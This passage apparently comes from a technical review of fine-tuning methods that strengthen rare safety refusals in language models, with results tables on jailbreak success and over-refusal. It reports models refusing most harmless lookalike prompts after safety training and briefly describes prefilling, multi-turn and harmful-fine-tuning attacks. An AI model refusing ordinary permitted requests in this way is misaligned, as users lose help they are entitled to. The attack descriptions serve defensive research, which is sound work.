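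*Data Synthesis and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Low-Resource NMT* (2026) fine-tuned a model on Q'eqchi', a Mayan language. Common words such as articles and pronouns dominated the gradient, so the model was failing to learn the language's rare suffixes. The paper used focal loss to correct this.

Focal loss also changes what the model learns when examples conflict. If 2% of the examples are refusals that the model can't distinguish from the rest, log loss teaches it to refuse with 2% probability, while focal loss with γ = 2 raises that to about 19%. This helps if those refusals are right and the model should refuse more widely, but if they are labelling errors, it raises the error rate nearly tenfold. Noise may also explain why focal loss did so badly in the mathematics tests by Jia and colleagues. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes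 a compromise that leaves out examples the model already predicts well and gives improbable tokens less weight. That would protect accuracy from noisy labels, but it would still weaken the training signal for "Sorry".

### Why extra weight can fade

A developer can also multiply the loss on every rare example by a constant. If 2% of the examples are refusals and each counts ten times, the odds of refusal in the weighted data rise from 1:49 to 10:49. A model that can't tell the rare context from the rest then minimises log loss by refusing 17% of the time instead of 2%. If the model learns to tell them apart, it can fit every example, and the extra weight affects only how quickly refusals in the rare context approach 100%.

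Byrd and Lipton found this pattern in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018), which tested weights of up to 256 to 1 on several kinds of network. The weights made a large difference early in training, but for most ratios the final model was indistinguishable from an unweighted one. L2 regularisation, an apparently unrelated penalty on large parameters, restored some of the effect, so a weight's influence depended partly on the strength of that penalty.

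Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explained mathematically why the effect of importance weights fades. Once a network separates its training classes, gradient descent moves its decision boundary towards the one with the widest margin between them, and that boundary doesn't depend on the importance weights.

Later work mostly agrees. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports the same fading in image classifiers, and finds that L2 regularisation preserves some effect of the weights but dropout does not. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) cites evidence that weights affect larger models less, and that losses which adjust the margin can still help rare classes. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) places the benefit of re-weighting early in training.

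These studies mostly concern classifiers. Language model fine-tuning often lasts only a few passes over the data, so the weights may still have an effect when training ends. But a developer who keeps training to reinforce a rare behaviour may find that the weights help less and less.

Rewriting the response in a training example may have a more lasting effect than changing the example's weight. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) selected training examples that strongly influenced a behaviour, such as declining to answer, in four open models. Rewriting their responses changed the behaviour more, and for longer, than reweighting the examples did. The pattern was similar for safety refusals. One likely reason is that extra weight only strengthens the response an example already contains, so it can't help if no example shows the desired behaviour.

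### Training on a model's own failures

In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) looked for the prompts on which a particular model most often fails. They sampled 64 of the model's responses to each of 5,000 jailbreak prompts, and three safety classifiers voted on whether each response was harmful. They kept the prompts with at least one harmful and one safe response, ranked them by the share of harmful responses, and fine-tuned the model on the hardest half. The target for each prompt was one of the model's own safe responses.

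Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct were tested on new jailbreaks, harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks ("lookalikes"), and plain harmless prompts. Some versions were also trained on an equal number of lookalikes with helpful answers.

| Training data | 8B: attacks that succeed | 8B: lookalikes refused | 8B: plain prompts refused | 3B: attacks that succeed | 3B: lookalikes refused | 3B: plain prompts refused |
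|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% | 20.1% | 14.3% | 5.1% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% | 1.1% | 90.0% | 55.1% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% | 0.9% | 91.4% | 43.5% |
| Hardest half and lookalikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% | 3.4% | 66.2% | 19.0% |
| Random half and lookalikes | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% | 6.8% | 52.4% | 13.7% |

Training on jailbreaks alone cut attack success from 11.5% and 20.1% to 1–3%, but refusals on two sets of harmless lookalike prompts rose from 14–22% to 74–94%. Adding lookalikes with helpful answers to the training data brought refusals down to 30–51% on the 8B model and 52–72% on the 3B model, but attack success rose by 2 to 6 points. Refusals rose much less in versions trained on the same number of plain harmless prompts, so the jailbreak examples caused most of the increase.

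Choosing the hardest prompts made little difference when the training data contained only jailbreaks. When lookalikes were added, choosing the hardest prompts prevented more attacks than choosing at random, but it also made the model refuse more lookalikes. On a second set of attacks, the 8B model trained on a random half of the prompts plus lookalikes did slightly worse than the original model, with 4.4% of attacks succeeding compared with 3.2%.

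Over-refusal matters most when the dangerous context is rare. Suppose one request in 1,000 is a jailbreak and the rest resemble the plain harmless prompts. In a million requests, the original 8B model would give 115 harmful responses and wrongly refuse about 45,000 harmless ones. Training on the hardest half would cut the harmful responses to 21 but raise the wrongful refusals to about 320,000. With lookalikes added, there would be 51 harmful responses and about 143,000 wrongful refusals. Preventing a catastrophe might justify that many wrongful refusals, but preventing a mildly inappropriate answer probably wouldn't.

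Safe responses were unlikely for only a minority of the prompts in this experiment. For the 8B model, the hardest half of the prompts started at a harmful response rate of about 9%, and only 5% of the prompts that Gupta and colleagues kept had a rate of 80% or more. They discarded the five prompts that always produced harmful responses, because there was no safe response to copy. They suggest that a safer model could write one for the target model to rephrase. Failures much rarer than one in 64 would also usually go unnoticed.

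### How many refusals to include

The right mix of refusals and helpful answers differs between models. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, training only on refusals made all five models refuse nearly everything. With helpful examples added, the best version of each model refused 90–93% of harmful prompts and 14–23% of harmless ones. For four models, the best mix contained only 5% refusals. Fanar, a model built for Arabic, needed 20%, because with 5% it refused only 79.0% of harmful prompts.

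The modified Qwen2.5-7B refused more harmless prompts than the original (18.6% versus 8.3%), but the modified Fanar refused fewer (14.0% versus 28.8%). Better safety therefore doesn't always require more over-refusal. But raising the target from refusing 90% of harmful prompts to refusing 95% meant wrongly refusing another 8 to 23% of harmless ones, and no tested version of Fanar reached 95%.

The harmful training examples were in Modern Standard Arabic, and the improvement carried over only partly to Arabizi (Arabic written in Latin letters). Qwen2.5-7B refused 43.3% of harmful Arabizi prompts after training, up from 30.0%, and three of the five models still refused fewer than 55%. A developer who wants reliable refusals in a rare context may need training examples from that context.

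### Extra weight on the words that start a refusal

Instead of giving a whole refusal more weight, a developer can single out the few words that matter most. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, call their version W-DOOR. It weights each refusal token by

(π*/π_ref)^(1/τ),

where π* is the token's probability under a safety-trained model and π_ref is its probability under the original. With their setting of τ = 5, a "Sorry" at 0.9 in the safety-trained model and 0.01 in the original gets a weight of about 2.5. If it starts at 0.0001, the weight is about 6.2.

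Zhao and colleagues also deliberately create a rare context by placing the start of a harmful answer before the refusal. This teaches the model to stop partway through a harmful answer. They add another term to the loss to make complete harmful answers less likely.

The Llama-3-8B results separate the effect of the weights from the effect of the other changes. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the harmful opening of the model's response. In a multi-turn attack, the conversation leads gradually to a harmful request.

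| Training | Prefilling attacks that succeed | Multi-turn attacks that succeed | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 52.1% | 40.9% |
| SFT with harmful openings | 7.1% | 51.1% | 39.6% |
| Same, plus lowering harmful responses (DOOR) | 5.5% | 48.9% | 40.7% |
| Same, plus token weights (W-DOOR) | 3.4% | 44.7% | 44.0% |

Most of the protection against prefilling came from adding the right context to the training data. Changing the weights added a further 2 points of protection but raised refusals of harmless prompts by about 3 points. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model learned to break off when it shouldn't because some of the added openings were harmless.

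*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* also favours unlikely tokens, but needs no example responses. In this work, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a model to respond in one language as it would if it also saw the request in English. The teacher, a frozen copy, gets the English translation and an instruction to reason in English. The student sees only the original request. For each token, the weight is

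teacher's certainty × (1 − student's probability of the teacher's preferred token).

The second factor is the reverse of DFT's weight. The program then rescales the weights so they average 1 over the response. If the teacher were equally certain of every token, "Sorry" in the 51-token refusal would get about eight times its unweighted signal. But because the method uses reverse KL, a "Sorry" with a probability of 0.01% in the earlier two-word example would still get a push of only about 0.01.

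On one multilingual test, the on-policy version cut Llama-3-8B-Instruct's attack success rate from 21.2% to 3.3% without the weights and to 2.0% with them. The weights helped all four models Qin and colleagues tested, but most of the improvement came from the English-language teacher. On tokens that mattered for safety, Llama-3 assigned the teacher's choice an average probability of about 72%, so many of these tokens were not especially unlikely.

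The training covered only English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, but the on-policy version also cut Llama-3's attack success rate in Swahili from 69.5% to 4.1%. For Qwen3-8B, the Swahili rate was still 63.8% with the best version. Nearly all of these cases were unusable answers, which the test counted as failures, and changing the weight on refusal tokens won't help a model that can't write a coherent answer in the language.

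### Protecting refusals during later fine-tuning

A developer can try to preserve a model's existing refusals while training it on something else. Wang, Shi and colleagues present one such method, PACT, in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (March 2026). They compared Qwen2.5-7B before and after its standard instruction and safety training and picked the 50 tokens whose probability had risen most in safe responses to harmful prompts. The top ten include "cannot", but also ordinary tokens such as "I", "or" and a comma.

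Raising the logits of these tokens by 5 in the base model cut attack success from 33.5% to 0.5%. Raising the logits of random tokens had almost no effect. During later fine-tuning, PACT penalises the model if its predictions for these 50 tokens move away from those of the safety-trained model.

In the main tests, models were fine-tuned on 4,500 ordinary examples and 500 harmful ones. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, attack success on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, rose from 7.0% to about 95% after ordinary SFT on each of three tasks. With PACT, attack success was between 13.5% and 29.5%, and accuracy on the tasks was at most about 3 points lower.

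In a step-by-step comparison on one task, the largest drop in attack success came from mixing in predictions that the safety-trained model made without seeing the prompt. Penalising changes to all tokens left attack success at 73.0%, restricting the penalty to the 50 tokens lowered it to 69.0%, and weighting them by importance lowered it to 51.5%. Mixing in the predictions made without the prompt then lowered it to 10.5%, because a harmful example can weaken the safety-trained model's own tendency to refuse.

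PACT can mostly preserve only the refusals that the safety-trained model would give. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct ended with an attack success rate of 0% on HarmBench, below its original 9.5%, but PACT's effect on over-refusal is unclear because the main results don't include harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

Replay, which mixes earlier safety examples into later training, can do more if it also corrects those examples. Developers of open models seldom release their safety data, so *GR-SAP* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) has the model generate both the requests and the responses. It then uses a classifier to flag unsafe responses and replaces them with safe ones. Fewer than 10% of the generated responses are unsafe, but the corrected cases make up half of the replayed data if there are enough of them.

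The comparison for Llama-3-8B-Instruct is nearly a direct test of whether a model's own likely responses are enough. The figures are averages over five fine-tuning tasks, with replayed examples making up 10% of the data.

| Replayed safety data | Harmful responses |
|---|---|
| None | 6.28% |
| The model's own responses, unfiltered | 5.91% |
| Unsafe responses removed | 4.99% |
| Unsafe responses corrected | 0.58% |

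Removing the unsafe responses, which works like rejection sampling, helped only a little. Most of the benefit came from correcting them, which gave the model safe responses to the requests it had got wrong. On OLMo-2-7B, which was already much safer, all the versions did about equally well.

More replay can make a model less safe. When Fang and colleagues raised the share of replayed data from 10% to 30% during mathematics training on GSM8K, Llama-3's harmful rate on WildJailbreak rose from 0.86% to 8.07%. They suggest that the larger volume of generated data adds noise. Accuracy on the new tasks usually fell by less than a point, but Mistral-7B lost 9 points on WinoGrande, a test of pronoun resolution. Public safety data can be a poor substitute for generated data. Replaying examples from one public dataset, BeaverTails, raised Llama-3's average harmful rate to 31.6%.

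### Matching the remedy to the rarity

These remedies address different kinds of rarity. The table also includes four from earlier sections: guided sampling, the unlikeliness reward, worst-case objectives and natural refusal wording.

| Remedy | What it addresses | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| TailSFT | Unlikely responses that later reinforcement learning needs to sample | Can stop while a response is still rare; tested only on capabilities |
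| Focal loss | Unlikely responses | Amplifies labelling errors |
| Heavier example weights | Rare contexts | Effect can fade once the model fits all its data |
| Self-mined hardness | Rare failures on known kinds of prompt | Severe over-refusal without harmless lookalikes |
| W-DOOR | Unlikely refusal openings, including after a harmful start | Slightly more over-refusal |
| Multilingual self-distillation | Unlikely refusals in rare languages | The model must refuse in English and be able to write the other language |
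| PACT | Likely refusals that later training could make unlikely | Doesn't teach new refusals |
| GR-SAP | Unlikely safe responses, through corrected examples | Needs a reliable safety classifier; too much replay can backfire |
| Guided sampling of hard prompts | Unlikely responses that ordinary sampling misses | Needs hints or many more samples |
| Unlikeliness reward | Unlikely good responses that sampling does find | Can penalise short refusals |
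| Worst-case objectives | Rare failures | The failure, or the situation behind it, must appear in training |
| Natural refusal wording | Stock refusals that are unlikely because of their wording | Much of the safety can still disappear in later training |
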